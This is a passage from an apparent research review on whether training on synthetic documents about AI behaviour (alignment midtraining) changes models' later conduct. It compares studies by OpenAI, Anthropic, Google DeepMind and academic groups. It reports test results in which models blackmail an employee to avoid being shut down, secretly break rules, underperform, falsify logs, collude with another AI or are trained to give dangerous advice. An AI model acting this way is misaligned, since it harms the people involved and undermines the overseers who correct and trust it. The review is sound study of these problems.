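The observation about existing chatbots compares Claude with a film character instead of with another Claude trained on different text, so it isn't evidence about the pretraining effect as defined earlier. Post-training could produce nearly all of a model's good behaviour and the two arms could still behave differently. Hu's experiment makes the right kind of comparison, but a reader of the post objected that a model may fall back on characters from its pretraining in situations that post-training never covered. If so,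 the documents would matter most in unusual situations, such as a long task in which the model has a chance to deceive someone, and ordinary chatbot behaviour would be little evidence of their effect.

### Three runs at OpenAI

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes a test on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. The team made three versions of a model that had finished ordinary pretraining. They trained one on 230,000 of the synthetic documents from Tice and colleagues in which an AI chooses well, about 340 million tokens. They trained another on the same number of documents in which an AI chooses badly, and the third skipped this stage. Neither set of documents was mixed with other text.

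All three versions then went through the same reasoning post-training, which imitated the company's production pipeline. It consisted of SFT followed by RL on mathematics, coding and question answering, with rewards for answers that a program could verify. The team left out safety training because it could have strengthened or weakened the effect of the documents and made the results harder to interpret. The finished models scored about equally on difficult science questions and competitive programming, so a difference in general ability is unlikely to explain any difference in behaviour.

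The team then gave the models three groups of tests, and the models reasoned before answering or acting in all of them.

| Tests | Aligned against misaligned documents | Either kind against no documents |
|---|---|---|
| Two-option questions from Tice and colleagues | Aligned documents give better scores | The version without documents falls in between |
| Seven chat tests | No consistent difference | Documents give equal or better scores |
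| Tasks with tools or code | No consistent difference | No significant difference on average |

On the two-option questions, the gap was smaller for the textbook questions than for the article questions that had inspired the documents. During RL, the scores of the aligned version and the version without documents stayed level or fell slightly. The misaligned version's score rose and then fell again, so more RL would not necessarily have closed the gap. The post's introduction says the effects of the misaligned documents tend to disappear during reasoning post-training, but its results section describes a clear difference between the three runs on these questions.

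The chat tests covered a wider range of behaviour. One measured compliance with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Another replayed real ChatGPT conversations chosen because they tend to draw out deception, and a second model checked the chain of thought for signs of it. Others tested whether the model would blackmail someone who threatened to replace it, remove safety checks while making a system more efficient, or give harmful advice. The aligned and misaligned versions differed clearly on only two of the seven tests. The aligned version did better on blackmail, while the misaligned version did better on dilemmas from fields such as health, economics and law, in which graders looked for concern about people's long-term welfare.

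The last group included tests for covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately underperforming, and coding problems that nobody could solve without cheating. The aligned version scored best on tests of colluding with another AI and of falsifying logs, but worst on a test of verifying a long document. Chance would produce about the same mix of results if the documents made no difference.

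Further RL changed the scores on the chat and agentic tests more than the documents did, as the AI Futures Project would have predicted. However, the chat scores improved during RL on every test except blackmail, whereas the AI Futures Project expected training on mathematics and code to make models more power-seeking. Dangerous habits might still appear with much longer RL, or with tasks that reward breaking rules.

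### What the three versions can identify

Each pair of versions answers a different question. Call the alignment scores Y₊ after aligned documents, Y₋ after misaligned documents and Y₀ without documents. The difference

Y₊ − Y₋

isolates the message of the documents, because the two sets have the same length, style and subject. The quantity

(Y₊ + Y₋)/2 − Y₀

measures what the two sets have in common, provided that their messages push the model equally far in opposite directions. Suppose the three scores were 72, 70 and 60. The message would account for only 2 points, while some shared property of the two document sets would have raised the score by 11.

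That shared property could be the topic of AI safety or the extra training itself, since the version without documents received 340 million fewer tokens of text. A fourth version, trained on neutral text, would separate the two. If it scored 68 in this invented example, extra training would explain 8 of the 11 points and the topic the other 3. OpenAI had no such control. Unrelated text can also change behaviour, as synthetic text about school subjects did in Lu and colleagues' experiments.

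OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents improved the chat scores by making alignment more prominent in how the model interprets a situation. This is plausible, because a model could learn from either set to notice choices between aligned and misaligned actions. OpenAI also suggests that a model that recognises alignment failures more easily might learn good behaviour from fewer examples during RL, and connects this to the finding that toxic pretraining text can make a model easier to detoxify.

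The two versions of the salience explanation predict different results. If the documents directly change how a model interprets a situation, models trained on them should lead from the start of RL. If the documents speed up learning, that lead should start small and grow. The learning version also needs an explanation of where the good behaviour came from, since this RL rewarded only correct answers. The team also raise the possibility that the documents made the models better at recognising tests.

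The results of Tice and colleagues give the salience explanation only mixed support. Their model did better than the unfiltered arm when documents about misbehaving AI were spread throughout training, but worse when the documents came late, as OpenAI's did.

### Why the results differ from those of Tice and colleagues

The two studies used the same documents and shared one test, but differed in almost everything else.

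| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 6.9 billion parameters | Similar to o4-mini, exact size undisclosed |
| Stage at which documents arrive | Throughout, in midtraining only, or after midtraining | Between pretraining and post-training |
| Dose | 5.5 billion tokens throughout, or 0.5 billion late | About 0.34 billion tokens |
| Mixing with other text | About 1% of each stage, or half of a short final stage | None |
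| Comparison arm | Same stages without the synthetic documents | Skips the document stage |
| Safety training | Part of both SFT and DPO | None |
| Training after SFT | DPO on preference pairs | RL on mathematics, code and question answering |
| Reasoning before answering | No reasoning-focused training | Yes, on every test |
| Tests | Two-option questions and a personality questionnaire | The two-option questions, chat and agentic tasks |

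The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Both found that models trained on aligned documents did better on the two-option questions than those trained on misaligned ones. OpenAI's negative results come from tests that Tice and colleagues did not run and that their models were mostly too weak to take. It is quite possible that these smaller models would also have shown no difference in a realistic chat.

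OpenAI's smaller gap on the shared questions still needs explaining. For comparison, the team quote alignment rates of about 60% and 75% from Tice and colleagues. These are close to the rates for the midtraining-only arms after post-training, which were 55% and 76% on the article questions. All three of OpenAI's versions scored much higher, which alone could make the gap in percentage points smaller. For example, if OpenAI's aligned version had scored 95%, the same odds ratio would have put the misaligned version at about 88%, a gap of 7 points instead of 21.

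Reasoning before answering could have raised the scores. The intended answers are mostly easy for a strong model to identify, so a model that reasons first may find them regardless of its training data. Model size could have the same effect.

RL is another candidate. Baines and colleagues found that midtraining had a much smaller effect after RL without written-out reasoning than after SFT, although their task, assigning crews to trading ships, was invented.

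The effect of the documents could depend on their share of all training text. OpenAI's 340 million tokens are not much less than the 500 million in the late arms of Tice and colleagues. But those arms had about 550 billion tokens of earlier text, and OpenAI's model probably had far more. If it had the 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens of Olmo 3, the documents would have made up about 0.006% of its training text, against 0.09% for the late arms. Lu and colleagues found that a final window of 0.0125% gave refusals almost no lasting protection. The OpenAI team also mentions that its dose may have been too small.

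Two differences seem more likely to have widened the gap than narrowed it. OpenAI's documents were not diluted with other text, which should make their effect stronger. In the study by Tice and colleagues, the most concentrated dose left the largest gap after post-training. The lack of safety training should also have made the misaligned documents' effect more visible, because nothing in post-training directly opposed it. That lack is unlikely to explain a smaller gap unless safety training somehow amplifies what the documents teach.

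The two studies don't show which of these explanations is right, because many factors changed together and each version or arm had only one training run. Tice and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers could isolate one factor fairly cheaply by applying reasoning RL to the midtraining-only arms and asking the same questions again. If the gap shrank to the size OpenAI found, RL or the reasoning it teaches would be a sufficient explanation without invoking model size or dose.

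### Constitution documents at Anthropic

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report a much more favourable result. They worked on a failure that Anthropic calls agentic misalignment, in which a model with a goal and tools takes a harmful action on its own initiative. In one fictional scenario, the model reads company emails, learns that an employee who is about to shut it down is having an affair, and can use the affair to blackmail him. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the employee in up to 96% of trials, according to Anthropic's shorter account of the research, *Teaching Claude why*.

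The team considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that it had mostly failed to cover it, because nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 was ordinary chat without tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model seemed to treat the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and to act as AIs do in such stories. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. This is close to what the reader of the AI Futures post had suggested, although different names could also change behaviour for reasons unrelated to pretraining.

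If the model falls back on expectations from pretraining, changing those expectations should help. The team tested this on the base models of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose pretraining had ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. They trained these models on synthetic documents, then on a small, general set of chat transcripts. Some documents discussed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. Others were stories about AIs that act according to it. None focused on blackmail or the other test scenarios.

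Even 14 million tokens of stories significantly reduced misbehaviour on the tests. A larger collection of over 300 million tokens, mostly about the constitution, cut the blackmail rate from more than 60% to 25%. The best mixture, which put more emphasis on stories, reduced it from 65% to 19%. The rate kept falling as the collection grew to 350 million tokens, though the smaller collections also differed slightly in content.

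To produce the documents, Claude first listed about a hundred kinds of document, then divided them into thousands of subtypes and drafted documents for each. A fresh copy of Claude rewrote every draft to fit the constitution better, and a final scoring step removed the weaker ones. For one set of roughly 12,000 stories, the team had Claude depict characters who set healthy boundaries, handle self-criticism and stay calm in difficult conversations. Adding these stories reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, but Kutasov and colleagues are unsure whether the psychological themes mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked as well.

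They also converted the documents into conversations in which a user asks about Claude's values and Claude answers. These taught the constitution less well than the documents did. The team suggest that models are used to learning facts from documents, whereas answering questions on an unfamiliar subject may teach a model that it is normal to make things up.

### Whether the improvement lasts through reinforcement learning

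The team prepared four versions of a model about the size of Claude Haiku and trained them all with RL in environments that target harmlessness. Before RL, one version received only SFT on general chat and agentic data. Another was trained on the constitution documents and then received the same SFT. The other two were trained on the documents and then received more specialised SFT, one on harmless conduct and the other on questions about the model's values.

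Only the comparison between the two versions with the same general SFT isolates the effect of the documents. The versions with specialised SFT show what it adds to a model already trained on the documents, but no version received specialised SFT without them. The design therefore can't show whether specialised SFT would have made the documents unnecessary.

Anthropic reports that the more aligned versions kept their lead throughout RL, both in avoiding misconduct and in showing actively admirable behaviour. The longer account makes the stronger claim that the documents interact positively with RL, which would require the lead to grow.

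This RL also encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the documents, since it rewarded harmlessness, whereas OpenAI's RL rewarded correct answers to technical problems and had no safety component. The two results are therefore compatible. Documents may establish tendencies that safety training builds on, but do little for a model whose later training is unrelated to them. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to hack rewards in environments that encourage it.

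Anthropic and OpenAI both compared models trained on aligned documents with models without this training, and both found substantially less blackmail after the training. In OpenAI's study, misaligned documents also reduced blackmail, but by less. Anthropic had no version trained on neutral or misaligned documents, so some of its fall from 65% to 19% may have come from the extra training or the documents' subject rather than their message.

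There is some evidence that what the documents said mattered. Anthropic's models that remembered the constitution better also blackmailed less and gave better answers to open questions about values. But a larger collection adds more training text of every kind, so better recall may partly just reflect more document training. Documents written to resemble ordinary web pages worked best, which would be surprising if only the extra tokens mattered.

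### A control with ordinary text

In *Constitutional Midtraining* (2026), Cho, Tice and colleagues include the neutral control that both companies lacked. They midtrained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents based on Anthropic's constitution, mixed evenly with high-quality pretraining text, and trained a control on ordinary text alone. All the models then went through SFT, followed by benign fine-tuning on school mathematics. They tested four variants of the constitutional model and averaged the results.

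The constitutional models blackmailed less often than the control at every stage, by 18.5 percentage points after midtraining, 18.7 after SFT and 17.5 after the mathematics training. SFT made every model more likely to blackmail, so the documents countered an effect of post-training. The constitutional models also kept an advantage on safety questions unlike those in their training.

Three other advantages disappeared after SFT. Right after midtraining, the constitutional models did better when a user pressed them over two turns, when two values conflicted, and when a prompt suggested that nobody was monitoring them. Cho and colleagues suggest that midtraining changes a model's default behaviour but not its ability to resist pressure. The blackmail scenario doesn't fit this distinction well, because it puts the model under pressure by threatening to replace it.

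Since the control also trained on documents, extra training alone can't explain the fall in blackmail. But the experiment had no misaligned arm, so it can't show whether the model needed to read about AIs behaving well or only about AI and ethics. It also had no arm that received the same constitutional content during SFT, which might have worked just as well. The post-training used no DPO or RL and was far smaller than that of the largest open models.

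### How much post-training can do without documents

Some of Anthropic's other experiments support the view that post-training data can strongly affect behaviour, but they also show that the effect depends on the data's quality. Anthropic fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declined temptations very similar to those in the tests. This lowered the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%, and with 85 million tokens of such transcripts it fell to about 1%.

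A set of chat conversations totaling only 3 million tokens achieved the same result. In each conversation, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice, so the assistant never has to act in a dilemma itself. The model trained on this chat data also did better on a broader automated assessment than the models trained on imitations of the tests. The chat data was far more efficient per token than the constitution documents, although the comparison is rough because the starting models and test averages differed.

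RL can also produce broad improvements without earlier training on synthetic documents. In later work, OpenAI added a small amount of data rewarding beneficial traits to an otherwise standard RL mixture. Baseline models started from the same point and used the same amount of RL compute. The model trained with the added data also behaved better in situations that data didn't cover. This comparison varies post-training and keeps the earlier stages fixed, the reverse of a midtraining experiment, so it can't show whether synthetic documents would have improved the model further.

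### Google DeepMind's difficulties with midtraining

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) compares documents and chat data more directly. The team wrote a short list of traits they wanted Gemini 3 Flash to have. They generated documents, such as forum threads, emails and research papers, that describe a world in which Gemini has these traits, and conversations in which it displays them. The method follows *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), which found that two models with the same alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values if they are first trained on documents about different specifications.

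In most of the conversations, a user asked for difficult advice in a single exchange, and the team chose four tests that differed from them. In one, the model acts as a therapist while a simulated patient tries over many turns to make it confirm a delusion. In another, an auditing model has five turns to make Gemini violate a particular trait, and decides before each turn whether to increase the pressure or change its approach. The remaining two tests involve tools and tempt the model to break constraints or leak information.

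Chat fine-tuning improved results on all four tests, by varying amounts. Midtraining helped on most of them and often added to the gain from chat data. General abilities stayed roughly the same. These models were not trained further with RL, so the study provides no evidence on whether the gains would last through it.

For many weeks before these results, midtraining brought no benefit and often damaged the model's abilities. Early versions could list the desired traits when asked but did not reliably show them in conversation. The team had better results starting from a pretrained checkpoint than from a chat model. Midtraining could make a chat model forget how to use tools, which can look like a refusal to misuse them.

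The documents also caused problems. In many early ones, a character criticised Gemini and then suddenly realised that it had been right, which the team think sent the model a mixed message. The chat data had similar faults. Examples meant to teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was vague taught it to ask even when a user wanted the sum of one and one. To find such patterns, Google DeepMind had a language model scan batches of examples for recurring features and count how often each occurred in the whole dataset.

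The companies' results may differ partly because some revised their documents more than others. OpenAI used an existing set of documents unchanged and tried one dose at one stage. Google DeepMind and Anthropic revised their documents repeatedly and could see how well each version worked. Their results are therefore better evidence of what midtraining can achieve after a lot of tuning than of what a first attempt would achieve. They may also be somewhat too optimistic, because researchers who choose among many datasets by test score will tend to pick some that were lucky on those tests. Anthropic kept the blackmail scenario out of its documents but still used the blackmail rate to compare them. A cleaner test would be to fix the documents first, train a matched control on neutral text, and then measure both models on agentic tests that nobody had used during development.

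## Factorial experiments that vary both midtraining and fine-tuning

The pretraining effect can depend on the post-training recipe, but comparing Anthropic's results with OpenAI's can't show how much, because the two companies' experiments also differed in many other ways. A factorial experiment addresses the problem by combining every corpus with every recipe. With corpora A and B and recipes P and Q, it needs four models:

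| | Recipe P | Recipe Q |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus A | Y(P(A)) | Y(Q(A)) |
| Corpus B | Y(P(B)) | Y(Q(B)) |

Each column contains one pretraining effect, and the interaction is the difference between the two:

[Y(P(A)) − Y(P(B))] − [Y(Q(A)) − Y(Q(B))].

This is the same additive interaction as in the before-and-after comparisons, with a second recipe in place of the model before post-training. If it is zero, the corpus shifts the behaviour by the same number of points under both recipes, and a developer could test the corpus with either. If it is large, the effect of the corpus under P is a poor guide to its effect under Q.

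### An invented job with two motives

Baines and colleagues built their main experiment around a fictional job in which an AI clerk assigns trading runs to crews of sailors. The clerk can have either of two motives. One is to follow the Charter, a set of rules that excludes crews without the skill or specialty for a run and crews that have already done three runs that week. Among the rest, the Charter favours the crew with the fewest runs that year, with three further tie-breaks. None of the rules involve cost. The other motive, Coin, is to choose the crew with the lowest total quote.

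The Charter arm trained on documents about clerks who follow the Charter, the Coin arm on documents about clerks who maximise profit, and a control arm on ordinary text only. In the largest matched comparison, the Charter and Coin arms each trained on about 190 million tokens of documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. Language models wrote both sets of documents from a shared plan of titles and audiences, and the model that wrote the plan was not given either rule, so the sets differ in little besides the motive they describe.

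All three arms then received the same instruction tuning on 100 million tokens, followed by fine-tuning on 8,192 example assignments. In the ambiguous version of these examples, both motives lead to the same choice. In one example, only a crew called Kest has enough skill for a run of difficulty 4. Kest also charges the least, 405 coins in total against 510 for the next cheapest crew. The example answer names Kest and gives no reason, so a model can learn the task from it without learning which motive to follow.

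In other versions, some or all of the examples force a choice between the motives and show the clerk following one of them. Every test case forces this choice.

### How a few examples change the effect of the documents

The table shows how often each version of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 110 billion parameters, chose the Charter's crew on the test. Each figure covers 3,000 decisions.

| Midtraining | All ambiguous | 2% favour Charter | 2% favour Coin | All favour Charter |
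|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter documents | 90% | 92% | 13% | 98% |
| Ordinary text | 37% | 77% | 5% | 98% |
| Coin documents | 5% | 38% | 0% | 92% |
| Charter minus ordinary text | 53 points | 15 points | 8 points | 0 points |

After ambiguous fine-tuning, the midtraining documents largely determine the choice. But when 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples favour profit, the Charter arm's rate falls from 90% to 13%. The effect of the Charter documents, relative to ordinary text, falls from 53 percentage points to 8, so the interaction is 45 points.

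As with washout, the size of the interaction depends on the scale used to measure it. The odds ratio between the two arms falls from about 15 to about 3, but the ratio of their rates barely changes, going from 2.4 to 2.6. A developer who needs the model to follow the Charter will care most that it does so only 13% of the time.

Increasing the Charter documents to a billion tokens helped very little, and the rate after the same 164 examples was 17%. After ambiguous fine-tuning, the Charter arm kept choosing the Charter's crew even as the team raised that crew's price, but after the 164 examples it chose that crew much less often at higher prices.

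The figure of 2% makes the documents look weaker than they were. The other 98% of examples fit both motives, so every example that could distinguish between them favoured profit. These examples also came last and had the same form as the test, whereas the documents only described such decisions. But one-sided evidence can't be the whole explanation, because most of the documents' effect also disappeared when Baines and colleagues used a mixture in which 10% of examples favoured the Charter, 10% favoured profit and the rest were ambiguous.

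The Coin documents had a more lasting effect. The paper's full results show that the Coin arm still chose profit (46%) more often than the Charter (38%) after 164 examples favouring the Charter, although the paper's text describes a reversal in both directions. The control arm chose the Charter 77% of the time after the same examples, so the Coin documents still lowered that rate by 39 points. Profit-seeking may be easier to maintain because it was already in the pretraining data, whereas the Charter was new.

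### Rules that the fine-tuning leaves out

When every example favours the Charter, both the Charter arm and the control arm follow it 98% of the time. The documents add nothing here because the examples are enough to teach the rules. They could still be useful for rules that no example demonstrates. This is one of the main reasons for using them, since developers can't show a model every situation it will meet.

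The examples depended on only five of the Charter's seven rules for choosing a crew. The other two, the weekly limit and one of the tie-breaks, appeared in the documents. On tests that depended on these two rules, the documents raised the rate at which GLM-4.5-Air applied them from 19% to 53%, and the rate for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model from 26% to 37%. Baines and colleagues call this weak generalisation. GLM-4.5-Air's gain of 34 points is substantial, but it still applied the rules only about half of the time, which isn't reliable.

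Part of the gain came from demonstrations in the documents. About half of the Charter documents worked through a specific case, and the rest described the practice in general terms. When the team replaced the worked cases for the two missing rules with the same amount of general description, the gain shrank in both models. In a related test on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the team removed the worked cases for all the rules and used ambiguous fine-tuning. The model chose the Charter's crew 37% of the time, compared with 65% with the worked cases and 22% without any Charter documents. Much of the documents' effect therefore seems to have come from examples of the behaviour, which developers can't supply for situations they haven't foreseen.

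A second invented setting gave a more discouraging result. The team wrote documents about "Python 4", a fictional version of Python, then fine-tuned models on programs that used four of its rules, such as ending every line with two semicolons, but not four others, such as writing logical operators in capitals. The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air used the rules when a problem called for them.

| Rules and midtraining | No examples | 256 examples | 1,024 examples |
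|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated rules, Python 4 documents | 75.8% | 90.4% | 91.2% |
| Demonstrated rules, ordinary text | 0.0% | 79.5% | 77.1% |
| Omitted rules, Python 4 documents | 74.6% | 67.8% | 49.6% |
| Omitted rules, ordinary text | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The examples made the model better at the rules they showed and worse at the ones they left out. After 1,024 examples, the documents still made a difference of about 50 points on the omitted rules, but the scores of two smaller Gemma models fell much further, to 24% and 9%. Baines and colleagues found the decline surprising, but it may have happened because they picked training programs that didn't use the omitted rules. A model that imitates a thousand such programs may learn to write code without those rules, even though no program contradicts them.

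### Reinforcement learning in place of examples

Baines and colleagues also replaced the ambiguous examples with RL on the same assignments. This required a model that could already reason, so they trained a base model on the documents and added the weight changes to the developer's finished assistant, a step they call grafting. After RL without written-out reasoning, the effect of the Charter documents was only 8 points, and both arms mostly chose profit.

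The comparison figure for supervised fine-tuning is less certain. The paper's main text reports an effect of 34 points for the grafted models, but its full results list Charter rates of 40% and 20%, a difference of 20 points. The effect under RL is smaller than both figures. The Charter graft had received 190 million tokens of documents, while its control's training corresponded to a dose of 50 million, so the two models differed in the amount of training as well as its content.

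The models' starting points may explain why RL weakened the effect. Before any training on the task, the Charter graft already chose the profitable crew slightly more often than the Charter's crew (32% against 26%). On ambiguous assignments, acting on either motive earns full reward, so RL could have amplified this small lean towards profit.

When the model wrote out its reasoning, the Charter documents gave a moderate advantage before RL, and this advantage shrank slightly during RL. The model often reasoned about the Charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, but then chose profit.

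RL doesn't always suppress what the documents taught. In the Python 4 setting, a grafted model almost never used the new rules at first. After a short round of examples and then RL, it used the demonstrated rules more than 70% of the time. It again used the omitted rules far less often, about 20% of the time.

### Applying the interaction test to earlier work

The crew task is artificial, but Baines and colleagues also repeated two experiments by Li, Wichers and colleagues. In one, a model first trains on documents that connect a taste for cream cheese either to affordability or to America, and fine-tuning then teaches it to favour cream cheese. The claim is that the documents determine whether the model learns from the cheese examples to value affordable things or American things more generally.

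This claim is about an interaction. Documents that praise America might make a model more pro-American even without the cheese examples, and anyone comparing only fully trained models would mistake this for an effect on how the examples generalise. Baines and colleagues therefore trained four versions of each of six models, using the documents only, the examples only, both, or neither. Of the 12 interactions, six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were statistically indistinguishable from zero. There was no consistent pattern across models. Mistral's Nemo had the largest interaction for affordability (0.20) and almost none for America (0.01), while Llama had the largest for America (0.16) and a slightly negative one for affordability.

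The other experiment is closer to a real safety problem. It measures how often a model with tools takes harmful actions such as blackmail after fine-tuning that includes some examples of bad conduct. The rates below are for Qwen2.5-32B.

| Midtraining | No bad examples | 2% bad examples |
|---|---|---|
| Documents about the specification | 6% | 31% |
| No such documents | 44% | 65% |

Baines and colleagues stress that the rate in the first row rises from 6% to 31%, so the documents don't prevent the damage. But the rate rises almost as much without the documents. The documents' advantage is 38 points without bad examples and 34 with them, an interaction of only 4 points. As an odds ratio, the advantage falls from about 12 to 4. The documents therefore kept much more of their effect here than in the crew task. This may be because the other 98% of the fine-tuning examples here showed good conduct,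 whereas in the crew task they were neutral between the motives.

The team acknowledge several other limits. Most combinations have only one training run, and at least one of those runs produced an odd result. When both the documents and the 164 examples favoured profit, GLM-4.5-Air chose the profitable crew only 62% of the time, because the other 38% of its answers contained no readable assignment. The instruction tuning was also short, with about a tenth as many tokens as Olmo 3's full post-training, and the main experiments had no preference training. AI companies may have better methods for writing and using documents. These limits mostly affect how far the numbers apply elsewhere, and the experiments still show that the same documents can have a large effect under one training recipe and almost none under another.

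### Documents meant to change what later training teaches

Documents can also be designed to limit the harm of later training, in which case their effect should appear only after that training. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tested this on Nemotron 3 Super, an open base model with 120 billion parameters. They added a token to its vocabulary to name a quarantine mode. They then trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents in which AIs behave badly in this mode and well otherwise, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text.

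After general SFT on 200,000 conversations, the team fine-tuned the model to give dangerous medical, financial and sporting advice, with a system prompt throughout saying that it was in quarantine mode. Training on dangerous advice normally makes a model misbehave in other areas too, but here the model was supposed to attribute the bad behaviour to the mode. The team then tested it without the new token.

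To test whether the system prompt alone has this effect, the team gave another model the same prompts but no documents, with the mode's name spelled out in existing tokens. That model gave risky advice 49% of the time and misbehaved on 41% of the broader tests. The rates were 21% and 17% for the model with documents on all three kinds of bad behaviour. Before the training on dangerous advice, its rates had been 0% and 2%, so a test at that stage would have missed the benefit.

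The design does not fully separate the two factors, because the main comparison has no model trained on the documents and then on the bad advice without the quarantine prompt. Such a model would show whether the documents make a model more resistant to bad advice in general. Documents about a harmless mode, such as one where the AI relates everything to baking, also reduced misbehaviour, by about 9 points on risky advice and 13 on the broader tests. Some of the benefit may therefore come from learning that any behaviour can be confined to a mode.

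The protection was also easy to undo. The team tested the model with prompts that hinted at the training context without using the new token:

| System prompt in the test | Risky advice | Broader misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| "You are an AI assistant." | 21% | 17% |
| The same, "in sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| The same, "in simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| The same, "in quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

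With the word "quarantine", the model gave risky advice about as often as the model that never saw the documents. The team had chosen a new token partly because it would have no ordinary meaning, but the documents evidently connected the token to related words.

O'Brien and colleagues then replaced the examples of dangerous advice with RL that rewarded it. Without any protection, misbehaviour rose almost to its maximum. The documents covering all three kinds of bad behaviour kept it near zero in every run. Documents covering only one kind did not do so reliably, and those about harmless modes failed. In the supervised experiments, 300 million tokens of text worked best, and with 1.8 billion the rate of risky advice was 38%. The team suggest that, with so many examples, the model may learn the bad behaviour better than the condition attached to it. Settings chosen for this model also transferred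 poorly to a smaller and a larger model in the same family.

Inoculation prompting, a simpler method, did at least as well in most tests. It uses no special documents and, during the harmful training, just adds a system prompt that openly asks for harmful advice. It reduced risky advice more than any of the documents did and reduced broader misbehaviour by about as much, although the documents covering all three kinds were more consistent in the RL runs that rewarded only dangerous advice. The results are good evidence that midtraining can change what a model learns from later data, but they only weakly support the idea that developers need midtraining for this purpose.

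### When the later training is unrelated

Later training can also weaken a value without opposing it. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, taught Llama 3.1 8B to show compassion for animals, either through about 3,000 synthetic documents or through questions with compassionate answers. The documents presented concern for animal welfare as a normal part of competent work and did not tell the model what to value. The model trained on documents scored 77% on a new 26-question test of moral reasoning about animals, and the model trained on questions and answers scored 40%. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 samples of unrelated instruction tuning. (The paper's list of contributions says that the effect survives later fine-tuning, which conflicts with this result in its abstract.)

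The starting gap doesn't isolate the effect of data format. The documents supplied 5.12 million relevant tokens, while the question-and-answer model trained on only about 190,000 because its loss counted only the answers. The comparison of formats also started from a model that its developer had already finished post-training, so the documents came later than midtraining usually does.

The washout contrasts with the results of two experiments on much larger models, where unrelated training did not erase the documents' effect. On the crew task, the Charter documents still had a large effect after 100 million tokens of general instruction tuning. In the constitutional midtraining experiment of Cho, Tice and colleagues, the reduction in blackmail stayed almost constant in points through SFT and mathematics training, so its additive interaction with those stages was close to zero. The animal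 study also trained only a small set of added weights, which may have made its effect easier to overwrite. But model size and training method can't fully explain the difference, since the constitutional model lost three of its other advantages during the same SFT.

### Which stage leaves the stronger mark

A factorial design can also compare the stages with each other. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) does this for cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgment. For instance, a model with a framing bias might prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two are equivalent.

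The team took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and fine-tuned each on two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. Each model had originally been paired with one of these datasets, so the design adds the swapped pairings. With three seeds per combination, this gave 12 models. The team measured 32 biases in each model by comparing its answers to a neutral prompt with its answers to one designed to trigger the bias, then treated the 32 scores as the model's coordinates in a 32-dimensional space.

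If pretraining matters more, models with the same base should lie closer together than models with the same instruction data. The team measured this with the silhouette score. For each model, let a be its average distance to others in its group and b its average distance to the other group. The score is the average of

(b − a) / max(a, b),

which is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups and close to 0 when the grouping makes no difference. Grouping by base model gave 0.104, grouping by instruction data gave 0.028, and random grouping gave 0.014. Base models therefore predict the biases better, but even this grouping is loose. The average distance between models was 1.18 within a group and 1.33 between groups.

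The base model's influence is clearer in individual biases. On a test of whether a conclusion's believability affects judgments of its logic, both base models scored near zero. After their original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction datasets, most OLMo models stayed negative and most T5 models stayed positive. The direction of the bias therefore depended mainly on the base model, even though the bias was hardly visible before fine-tuning. The choice of instruction data produced visible differences among the OLMo models but not among the T5 models, which suggests an interaction.

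"Pretraining" here covers everything that distinguishes the two base models, including their architecture and size, so the result can't be attributed to their training text. Llama 2 and Mistral are much more alike in size and architecture, and versions of them fine-tuned by other developers also grouped by base model. This second comparison reduces the concern, but the fine-tuning of those versions was not controlled.

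These results are compatible with the crew task, where 164 examples outweighed 190 million tokens of documents, because the measured influence of each stage depends on how much the experiment varies that stage. Itzhak and colleagues compared two different base models and two general-purpose instruction datasets, and neither dataset was meant to change these biases. Baines and colleagues gave the same base model different documents, then fine-tuned it on examples of the exact decision they would test. Fine-tuning OLMo and T5 on examples that oppose their biases would be a closer parallel to the crew task, and it might reverse those biases just as quickly.

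## Tests that tell knowledge from disposition

When two arms answer a safety question differently, the models may differ in what they know or in what they tend to do. A model trained on almost no text about AIs deceiving their evaluators might avoid the deceptive option because it barely understands that option. Another, trained on millions of stories about honest AIs, might choose the honest option because it recognises the answer the testers want, but still deceive someone in the middle of a long task.

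A disposition to give aligned answers should persist when a model learns new information or meets an unfamiliar question. If the model gives aligned answers only because it lacks some information, supplying that information should change them, and if it is relying on recognising the desired answer, it should do worse on questions where that answer is hard to recognise. In Tice and colleagues' study, the model trained on filtered data gave fewer misaligned answers than the one trained on unfiltered data, but the filtered data contained little about AI of any kind, so the model may have had a better disposition or understood the questions less well.

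Disposition here means only a regularity in behaviour. A model can have one whether or not it has anything like desires.

### From recall to choices that cost something

Researchers can separate knowledge from disposition by giving every arm a series of tests. The examples in the table come from Baines and colleagues' crew task, in which an AI clerk can choose by either the Charter's rules or the lowest price.

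| Test | Example | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
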